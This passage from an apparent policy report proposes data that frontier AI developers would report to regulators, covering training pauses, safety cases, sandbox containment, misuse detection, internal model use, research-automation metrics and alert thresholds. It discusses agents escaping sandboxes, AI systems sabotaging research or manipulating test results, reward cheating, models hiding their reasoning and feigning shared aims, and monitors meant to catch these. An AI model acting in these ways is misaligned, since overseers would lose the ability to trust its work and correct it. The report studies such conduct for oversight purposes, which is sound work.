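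Pauses in training are harder to interpret because they differ in scope and length. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, put its largest planned run on hold for longer, and separately stopped individual workloads. A yes-or-no field for "training paused" would not have recorded these differences. A useful entry would give the dates, the runs affected, the reason for the pause and the evidence required to restart.

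The evidence for restarting a training run deserves more attention than the evidence for pausing it, because a pause usually follows the problem that caused it, while a restart comes before a new period of risk. The regulator should also avoid counting a high number of pauses against a developer, because developers could lower that number by continuing to train when they ought to stop.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

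OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a more demanding condition for continuing a run. It argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI models as well as deploying them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

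The technical argument would have three parts:

- Alignment training: Staff and AI agents would check training data and repair faulty tasks so that the model does not earn rewards by cheating. Developers would also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block progress.
- Containment: Developers would strengthen the sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents work, and attack them repeatedly to find flaws. They would store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.
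- Monitoring: Monitors would aim to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

The proposal also covers how the company would reach its decision, according to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague would look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If staff later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company would immediately begin pausing all related runs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a developer should be able to trace everything it has used a misaligned model for, such as generating data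 or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They would still fill a gap in how OpenAI complies with the law. The risk processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its duties in California and the EU, apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, while a safety case for training would come before deployment. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

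Judged by the five questions, a safety case's one great strength is that it directly supports a decision to continue or stop. Like the written assessments that current laws require, safety cases are hard to compare with one another. They also contain security details that few people should see. 卜's account includes access for internal oversight bodies and auditors but does not mention regulators. A regulator could leave the full document with an auditor and routinely collect a short record of the version, the decision, any unresolved objections and the main measurements behind each claim.

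Those measurements matter because a confident claim may rest on little evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its sandbox is secure because agents failed to escape in 300 attempts. If the true escape rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in 300 independent attempts, so the test cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. At that rate, a million training episodes would produce nearly 10,000 escapes. The real number would be lower if agents tried less hard to escape in ordinary training than in the test. The regulator can only assess this if the developer reports the number of attempts along with the result.

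### Usage, misuse and safeguards after release

After release, the most basic signal is how much people use the model. Developers would report usage trends, which Kolt and colleagues would reserve for governments, along with the fields in which a model is used and the tasks it performs. This information helps a regulator decide which products to examine first.

Developers need to report usage in more than one unit. A person asking a question may generate one request, while an agent repairing a program may generate 500. If customers switch from chatting to using agents, requests could rise sharply with no increase in customers. Reporting requests, active accounts and agent tasks separately would make this shift clear.

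Companies detect misuse only after someone has attempted it, but a rise in one category can show where to strengthen safeguards before an attempt succeeds. The categories must be the same for every company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no standard system for classifying AI incidents and asks whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or several. The same problem arises with misuse. If one person sends 400 versions of a prompt, a company could count 400 attempts or one offender. Reporting the number of requests and the number of accounts solves most of the problem.

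Reports should have separate fields for blocked attempts, which are evidence that a safeguard worked, and safeguard failures, in which the model provided help it should have refused. Developers can measure failures with the fixed monthly test and by counting confirmed cases among real users. An outside body could keep some of the test prompts secret and replace them regularly to make the test harder to train for. The count of confirmed cases is harder to game in that way, but a company that investigates less will find fewer of them.

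A list of changes to safeguards mainly helps regulators interpret the other figures. If a company relaxes a filter on 10 May and blocked attempts halve in June, a regulator who doesn't know about the change might conclude that misuse had fallen. Full details of a filter could help attackers, but a date and a one-line description of each change would usually be enough.

Regulators also need to see improvements after release that training compute doesn't measure. The UK government's document suggests a new risk assessment when a model gains tools or plugins, and a large increase in computation per query deserves similar attention. The median can fail to show such an increase, because it will barely move if 1% of queries begin using 1,000 times as much computation as before. A developer should also report the level that only one query in 1,000 exceeds. This figure is easy to measure consistently,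 although it reveals something about the developer's costs.

### Why counts need denominators

Suppose two developers each report 400 blocked attempts to get help with cyberattacks in one month. If one handled 10 million requests and the other 1 billion, their rates are 40 and 0.4 per million. The raw counts don't show this hundredfold difference, which needs an explanation. The smaller service may attract far more attackers for its size, or the larger one may be missing most of them.

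A rate based on all requests can mislead, because unrelated use also changes the total. Suppose 200,000 of the smaller service's 10 million requests concern computer security. The 400 blocked attempts are 0.2% of those 200,000. If the company then wins a large translation contract and its total doubles to 20 million, the overall rate falls from 40 to 20 per million, even though cyber misuse has not changed and the rate among security requests is still 0.2%. Developers should send the raw counts, including the number of requests in each sensitive field, and let the regulator calculate the rates.

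A rise in detected misuse may also reflect a better detector. Two properties of the detector help to separate the explanations. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are misuse, and recall is the share of all misuse that the detector flags. Together they give an estimate:

actual misuse = flagged requests × precision ÷ recall

If a detector flags 500 requests with 80% precision and 40% recall, the estimated number of misuse attempts is 500 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. Suppose the company improves recall to 80% and the detector flags 1,000 requests the next month, with the same precision. Flagged requests have doubled, but the estimate is still 1,000 because the amount of misuse has not changed.

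A detector's recall is hard to measure. A developer can insert known examples of misuse and count how many the detector catches, but real attackers may use methods that nobody has thought to insert. Reading a random sample of traffic doesn't help much when misuse is rare. At one attempt per million requests, a reviewer who read 10,000 requests would most likely find nothing. Estimates of misuse are therefore better for tracking one company's trend than for establishing the true amount. When a company upgrades its detector, running the old and new versions together for a month would show how much of any increase in detected misuse came from the upgrade.

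Automated monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The share may be different for deliberate misuse, but the finding is a good reason to record whether a company learned of each case from its own monitors, its staff or someone outside.

### A specimen data sheet

The following sheet is an illustration based on the sources above, and no regulator currently uses it. The frequencies are suggestions. The sheet leaves out metrics of internal use, which need different units. "Testing body" means a public institute that evaluates models. For open-weight models, developers could complete the last six rows only for services they run themselves.

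| Field | Unit | Frequency | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run dates and total compute | Dates; FLOP, expected and actual | 30 days before the run, then monthly | Regulator and testing body | Schedule tests and apply legal thresholds |
| Computing cluster | Site, owner and peak operations per second | Before the run and after any change | Regulator and security agency | Protect the site and check declared compute |
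| Training data | Tokens, in total and by sensitive field | Before the run | Regulator | Choose specialist tests |
| Expected capability | Score range on named tests, with 80% probability | Before the run | Regulator and testing body | Prepare safeguards and identify surprises |
| Checkpoint results | Score, number of questions and test conditions | At each doubling of compute, and at least every 14 days | Regulator and testing body | Compare progress with the forecast |
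| Agents' access in training | Number of environments at each of four levels | Monthly | Regulator | Find agents that could affect outside systems |
| Containment tests | Escapes and attempts | Monthly | Regulator and security agency | Check whether access limits work |
| Pauses and restarts | Dates, runs affected, cause and restart evidence | Monthly | Regulator | Examine decisions to resume |
| Safety case | Version, decision and unresolved objections | Before starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning | Regulator; full text to auditor | Verify that a review took place |
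| Usage | Requests, accounts and agent tasks, by field | Monthly | Regulator | Provide denominators and set priorities |
| Detected misuse | Requests and accounts, by category and source of detection | Monthly | Regulator; combined totals to other developers | Identify trends and shared threats |
| Detector accuracy | Precision and recall, in per cent | Monthly and after each upgrade | Regulator | Separate more misuse from better detection |
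| Safeguard failures | Prohibited requests answered and attempted in a fixed test; confirmed cases in use | Monthly | Regulator and testing body | Decide whether safeguards need repair |
| Changes to safeguards | Date and one-line description | Monthly | Regulator | Explain breaks in the figures |
| Tools and computation per query | List of tools; operations per request at the median and at the level one request in 1,000 exceeds | Monthly | Regulator and testing body | Decide whether to test the model again |

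## Choosing data about internal use and AI research automation

A regulator would learn little from the data sheet above about what a company does with a new model before outsiders can use it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives this as an example of why internal use needs its own reports. Figures on public use and misuse would have been blank for those six weeks because the model had no public users.

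Internal models can also do things that the versions customers use cannot. They may work inside the company's training systems, safety tests and private code, sometimes with access to model weights. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Outside testers and users, who find many of the faults in released models, never see some of these systems.

A fault in an internal model can also spread to later models. If a model writes flawed training data or misgrades another model's answers, the next model may learn the error and then help train the one after it. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound over several generations and be hard to detect. Public tests don't measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

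### What to ask about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, proposes 15 questions under four headings. One of them concerns inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions). The last two columns summarise how the paper would divide the answers between the public and regulators or other trusted third parties.

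| Head | Questions | Suitable for the public | Better kept confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to public ones? How do they score on tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of internal inference runs on them? Where are they far ahead of public models? | Test scores; the model's family, after a short delay | Detailed allocation of computing power |
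| Usage | Which tasks do they perform? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | A general list of tasks | The specific pipelines, the degree of autonomy and gaps in review |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? | Alignment training methods and an outline of safeguards | Details of monitors and their weaknesses |
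| Governance | Which uses are prohibited? What rules and reporting channels apply to staff? Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond? How often does it review its practices? Who has access? | Staff policies and an outline of how the company handles concerns | Access lists and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues' definition covers any model that does "privileged" work such as AI research, evaluation or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. The IAPS guide focuses on systems riskier than anything the company has released. A public model with its normal safeguards that generates training data for its successor would count under Charnock's definition but probably not under the IAPS one. Charnock's wider definition is better for tracking research automation, because the successor learns from the data whether or not the model that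 generated it is public.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in each model's release documents, because such a section could omit research unconnected to that model. They leave the definition of "significant change" to future work, but point to the test in the IAPS guide, under which a developer must send an update within 14 days if something invalidates its safety case.

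A 90-day reporting schedule alone could have missed the entire 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement. If that first use had invalidated the previous safety case, the IAPS deadline would have been 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The quarterly report would still help catch small changes that add up to a large one.

If a company can answer only a few of the questions, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with these four:

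- which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it has
- what share of training-pipeline changes human experts review

Only the last of these requires a number, and the developer should report the total number of changes with it. Suppose experts review 90% of changes while the monthly total rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The share reviewed stays the same, but the number of unreviewed changes rises from 100 to 1,000. The same reviewers would also have a tenth of the time for each change they check.

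### Indicators of misbehaviour and insider threats

The IAPS guide organises its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It applies these categories to a model acting on its own initiative and to an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model.

| Factor | Misbehaviour by a model | Threat from an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research and software tests; contribution to the company's real research; ability to reason covertly | Extra help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks compared with public models; resistance to prompts that defeat safeguards |
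| Motive | Behaviour in "honeypot" tests, where the model appears to have an unmonitored chance to misbehave; cheating to earn rewards; misbehaviour in real use | Staff vetting; records of security violations; statistics on managing insider risk |
| Opportunity | Tasks and permissions; monitoring; results of attempts to defeat the controls | Number of people at each level of access; logging; defences against outsiders who try to trick staff |

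Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means to cause harm. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes act as if they share their developers' aims when they do not. Regulators should therefore expect some of the easiest figures to collect, such as test scores, to become less reassuring.

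A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of its motives, but training can make that evidence less reliable. The guide cites at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are doing. Developers should report any such training alongside the results of monitoring the reasoning.

The number of people with access is much easier to interpret. If 40 people could use an unfiltered model in March and 400 could in June, the regulator would have good reason to ask why. But a description of how the company vets those people could help a malicious insider, so the guide would put the insider-threat data in a separate confidential annex. Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that nation-states may also try to steal internal systems, which makes the annex itself a valuable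 target.

Under the guide, developers can leave items out of a report, but they should explain why, so that a regulator can tell an irrelevant test from a relevant one that the company skipped.

### Fourteen metrics of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between the human oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

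| How developers collect the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; misalignment tests; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score |
| Staff surveys | Views on AI use and productivity; AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Monitoring of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; AI subversion incidents |
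| Company records | Number of researchers and their performance; distribution of compute; capital share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

They recommend that governments consider four of these for confidential reporting: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share of spending.

#### AI use in high-stakes decisions

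Staff would complete a short survey whenever the company made a major decision, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. They would record whether an AI system proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the documents or flagged risks, and whether staff adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI system was to the decision and describe how people oversaw it.

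Suppose a company approves 20 training runs each quarter, and the number for which staff adopt an AI's recommendation largely unchanged rises from 4 to 12. AI is probably doing more of the research, and an error in its advice would affect more of the company's largest decisions.

The answers are subjective, and staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey doesn't measure the quality of decisions, so greater AI involvement doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The regulator and developer would need to agree on a list of decisions in advance, or the developer could leave out the ones in which AI mattered most.

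#### AI subversion incidents

This metric counts real attempts by AI systems to undermine research, for example by sabotaging experiments, inserting hidden weaknesses into code or manipulating test results. For each attempt, the developer would record the task, the model and its degree of autonomy, how staff detected the attempt and how severe it was. The developer would also assess whether the model was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The count includes failed attempts, so it is broader than a count of control incidents that caused damage.

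If attempts become more frequent or more severe, the research needs more oversight. But, as with detected misuse, a higher count may only mean that detection has improved, so the developer should also report what share of attempts its monitors catch.

Another of the 14 metrics can provide the detection rate. It comes from an experiment in which staff instruct an AI to sabotage research and measure how often the oversight system catches the sabotage. The result is only a rough guide, because a model acting on its own might use methods that the instructed one did not try.

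#### Distribution of compute

The developer would report how it divides its computing power between pre-training, later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external products. Internal inference includes running the coding and research agents that staff use. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, AI may be doing more of the company's research.

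Suppose a company's internal inference rises from 10 units to 30. If its external inference rises from 100 units to 300, the ratio of internal to external inference stays at 10%, and the company may simply have grown. If external inference rises only to 150, the ratio doubles to 20%, which is better evidence of automation.

The ratio can also change for commercial reasons, such as the loss of a large customer. More efficient models can hide an increase in automation, since agents could do twice as many tasks with the same computing power if each task took half as much. Companies would also need common categories, because one company might count an agent's work as an experiment and another might count it as inference.

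#### Capital share of research spending

This is the simplest of the four metrics to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If a company spends $600 million on compute for research, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other costs, its capital share is 60%. As AI takes over work that people used to do, spending on compute should rise relative to salaries.

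One large training run can have the same effect. If the company spends an extra $500 million on compute for one, its capital share rises to $1,100 million ÷ $1,500 million, or 73%, even if its staff work as before. Higher chip prices or wasted compute would also raise the share. The metric is easy to collect because it uses ordinary accounting data, but on its own it is weak evidence of automation.

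### Combined figures and industry totals

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each has different weaknesses. In the last example, the distribution of compute would show that the extra money went into training rather than research agents. Similarly, greater AI involvement in major decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-generated work are also rising.

Even a full set of metrics could miss a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that research may be almost fully automated while one human task still holds it back. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows how large this effect can be:

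overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

Developers should report which research tasks still depend on people, as well as how much AI does, because a small share of human work can limit the overall speed of research. If AI does 95% of the work 100 times faster and people do the other 5% at their old speed, research is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 100), or about 17 times as fast. If AI then does the last 5% 100 times faster too, research becomes 100 times as fast, although the automated share has risen by only five percentage points. At Anthropic, human code review had already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

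Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect some metrics as industry-wide aggregates, which reveal less about any one company's strategy. But an average can hide the company that most needs attention. If AI leads 20% of research at five companies and 80% at a sixth, the unweighted average is 30%. Aggregates would suit the public better than a regulator, which needs each company's figures to decide which ones to question. With very few companies, even a published total is revealing, because each company can subtract its own figure to learn about the others.

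### Anthropic's research automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed company measure so far, an index that rates research tasks on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

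Anthropic's Claude models led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, including 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

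Using Claude as the rater makes it practical to assess thousands of tasks, but the model that investigates the work and the model that rates it may misunderstand it in the same way. A new version of the rater could also change the index even if the work stayed the same. Human experts could re-rate a random sample. With 400 tasks and a true share of 26%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to confirm that the share was far above 1% but too large to tell 26% from 28%.

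A regulator would also need to know how the index weights tasks. If AI leads 26 out of 100 tasks but these are mostly short, they may account for only 10% of working time. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index, with third parties validating the results. That would be worthwhile only if the developers used the same weights and rating rules.

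Anthropic published two other sets of figures with the index. The first covers oversight of its agents. About 30,000 agents were at work at any time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action on that platform before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in a month with a billion decisions. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious went to people. These figures need to be reported with a detection rate, because a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things.

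The other set covers the resources devoted to safety. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. A single week is also a small sample, since one large experiment could change the share considerably.

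### How much faster research has become

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, but said it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

This is compatible with the sharp rise in the index. If the 26% of work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. To double the overall pace, the company would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast.

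METR later examined Anthropic using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded in October that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

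METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. METR compared the current pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with a hypothetical present without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast, less than a doubling. But METR's range is wide enough that a doubling due to AI is also possible.

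Staff surveys give much higher numbers. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that employees reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. People may overestimate their gains, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A worker who writes code four times as fast may also have to wait for experiments to finish. A regulator should collect survey results as background and judge the pace of progress from other measurements, such as the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score.

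### Why Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures cannot be ranked

OpenAI published its own measures in September. They include researchers' productivity, experiment speed, how staff use coding agents, how often agents succeed and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

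Anthropic and OpenAI treat human help differently. Suppose an agent completes most of a six-hour task but a researcher corrects it twice. Anthropic's definition of "leads" allows the person to correct the AI's course, so the task could count towards its 26% and look like successful automation. OpenAI's measure would record that the task needed intervention, which could look like a limit on automation.

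The denominators differ too. Anthropic calculates a share of all its research work, including work not given to agents, while OpenAI's success rate covers only tasks that agents attempted. A company could have an 80% success rate with agents while using them for only 10% of its research. Adding or averaging that 80% and Anthropic's 26%, or ranking the companies by these figures, would be meaningless.

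To allow comparison, both companies could give an outside body a sample of tasks from the same categories to rate by one set of rules. They could keep publishing their own measures, which are still useful for tracking each company over time.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that both companies have chosen measures, but neither has proposed the values that would trigger limits. They also argue that neither company measures whether staff understand the work they approve. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people could not, development of that work would stop until they could. A regulator could collect the number of these audits and the pass rate, and would learn more about oversight from them than from a count of approvals.

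### Developers' objections

The most straightforward objection is that the data could reveal trade secrets. A detailed breakdown of compute could reveal a company's research strategy, and news of a new model family could expose a training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest delayed publication, percentages instead of absolute amounts, and confidential reports for the rest. Anthropic has already published the percentage of its research compute that goes to safety, so at least one leading company finds that level of detail acceptable.

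Publishing the data could also intensify competition. A company that saw a rival move much of its computing power to automated research might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues consider the overall risk minimal but would still keep the most provocative figures confidential. Anthropic, by contrast, has urged other developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic thinks the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development. The risk of competition is a reasonable argument against publishing each company's compute figures, but a weak one against giving them to a regulator in confidence.

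Research benchmarks for agents are difficult to run reliably and require a lot of computing power. Charnock and colleagues reply that leading developers already publish many of these scores and that most of the cost would come from setting up the system. Large developers must also prepare California's quarterly summaries. This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate the money or staff time required. The IAPS guide would allow a short report when little has changed, which would limit the burden.

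Embarrassment is harder to deal with because confidentiality protects a company from bad publicity but not from a regulator's reaction. Charnock and colleagues accept that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining themselves closely, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because their reports create a written record that others could later use against them. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A written record deters false reports only if someone can compare it with what happened inside the company.

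### A specimen data sheet for internal use

This sheet selects from the proposals above and is only an illustration. The 14-day deadline comes from the IAPS guide, and the other frequencies are suggestions.

| Field | Unit | Frequency | Recipient | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or riskier internal model | First date of use, relation to public models and main differences | Within 14 days | Regulator and testing body | Many small updates may add up to a large change |
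| Work without human steering | Hours, at the median and for the longest run | Quarterly | Regulator | Long runs may involve only harmless tasks |
| Human review of pipeline changes | Total changes, number reviewed and median review time | Quarterly | Regulator | Reviewers may approve work they don't understand |
| AI-led research | Share of tasks and working time at each automation level; share that human raters confirm | Quarterly | Regulator; industry average to the public | The rater or the mix of tasks may change |
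| High-stakes decisions | Total, and number where staff adopted AI advice largely unchanged | Quarterly | Regulator | Staff may understate the AI's role |
| Subversion attempts | Number by severity, number of agent tasks and detection rate in tests | Quarterly | Regulator | Real attempts may be harder to detect than staged ones |
| Compute by use | Percentage in each agreed category | Quarterly | Regulator; industry total to the public | Efficiency gains can hide automation |
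| Capital share | Percentage of research spending | Quarterly | Regulator | One large training run can raise it |
| Research efficiency | Yearly percentage fall in compute needed for fixed test scores | Annually | Regulator and testing body | The gain may come from causes other than AI |
| Insider access | People at each access level; security violations | Quarterly | Regulator, in a confidential annex | Stricter enforcement may raise the number of recorded violations |

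## Setting alert thresholds

Even with every figure in these data sheets, a regulator needs to know which values call for a response. If the share of research led by AI rises from 26% to 35%, the regulator could file the figure, ask a question or require a safeguard. Bodkin and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's automation metrics still had no such thresholds in October 2026. OpenAI's separate safety framework does contain a threshold for the pace of AI self-improvement.

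Regulators and developers can agree on a threshold more easily before they know which models it will affect. By the time a monitored figure rises, the developer may already have planned around the new model.

### Pairing risk indicators with safeguards

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that society will accept. Ideally this is a probability and a severity over a period, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the method uses two kinds of indicator:

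- A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks.
- A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of times per month that users get past a model's refusals.

An if-then rule links the risk indicator to the control indicator. If the first reaches a stated value, the second must meet a stated value too. In the paper's fictional example, a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Its developer must then maintain level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot meet the required level of control must pause development until it can.

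The 60% score is an action threshold, so a regulator that wanted a warning would set its alert threshold at a lower score.

Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a major cyberattack, and experts estimate that a model scoring 60% would create a 10% chance if it had no safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least 90% of the risk. If the best available safeguards remove only 80%, the developer is limited to models whose risk without safeguards is 5% or less, which might mean a score of 45% or less. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this second situation, because few safeguards exist for the gravest risks and capability is the main thing developers can vary.

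Experts would supply the estimates in such a rule. For example, a panel could decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large listed company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a set of tasks chosen this way would have a real-world meaning, which most benchmark scores lack. But Campos and colleagues concede that it is hard to link capabilities to risks numerically with current methods.

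Control indicators need their own alert thresholds, because a safeguard can weaken while the model stays the same. If a monitor must catch at least 90% of staged attacks, the developer might have to tell the regulator when the rate falls to 94%. The alert threshold is above the action threshold here because a lower detection rate is worse.

Few companies have written rules of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on the safeguards around a released model, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to defeat them. Both papers come from the research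 organisation SaferAI, and the companies had never adopted its scoring scheme, but the numbers are missing from the documents however they are scored.

### Levels, trends, combinations and gaps

An alert threshold can take four forms. The values in the examples are invented.

| Form | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Agents complete half of all 20-hour tasks | A model is close to needing stronger safeguards | It shows nothing about the speed of change |
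| Rate of change | The AI-led share of research rises by 10 percentage points in a quarter | Growth is fast, even from a low base | Chance variation can look like growth |
| Combination | The AI-led share exceeds 40% and people review less than half of all code changes | Two tolerable figures add up to a problem | A developer can keep one figure just short of its line |
| Missing data | A checkpoint's test result is five working days late | The developer skipped a test, or the test failed | Ordinary delays also trigger it |

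OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, is a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months. Requiring several months prevents one lucky result from counting, but it also delays confirmation that the threshold has been met. If a generation took ten months in 2024, the company would have to produce one every two months to meet the threshold, and it could complete two or three before anyone could say that the pace had lasted. A regulator could keep OpenAI's wording for the action threshold and ask for an alert the first time a generation takes less than, say, half the 2024 time.

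Rates are also harder to measure than levels, because each one depends on two uncertain readings. A score near 50% on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A 10-point rise from one quarter to the next could therefore easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points, and the same rise would be convincing.

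Requiring more than one indicator to cross its threshold before an alert is raised can reduce false alarms. Suppose a regulator watches ten unrelated indicators, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in any quarter. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If an alert required any two to cross, the chance of a false alarm would drop to about 9%, but a real problem visible in only one indicator would raise no alert. A reasonable compromise is to let any one of the most serious indicators, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, raise an alert alone and to require two of the weaker ones.

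A missing-data threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid the other thresholds by not running the tests. When the alert is triggered, the regulator should first ask why the data is missing, because the cause may be a broken server. If no result arrives by a second deadline, the regulator could assume that the model has reached the action threshold until the developer shows otherwise, which would give the developer a strong reason to finish the test.

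Some relevant changes happen outside the company. Campos and colleagues recommend watching for greater use of AI in cybercrime and for better tools that other people attach to a model. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring such changes. A regulator is better placed to monitor them than any single developer, because it can draw on police reports and data from several companies.

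### How reporting delays lower the alert threshold

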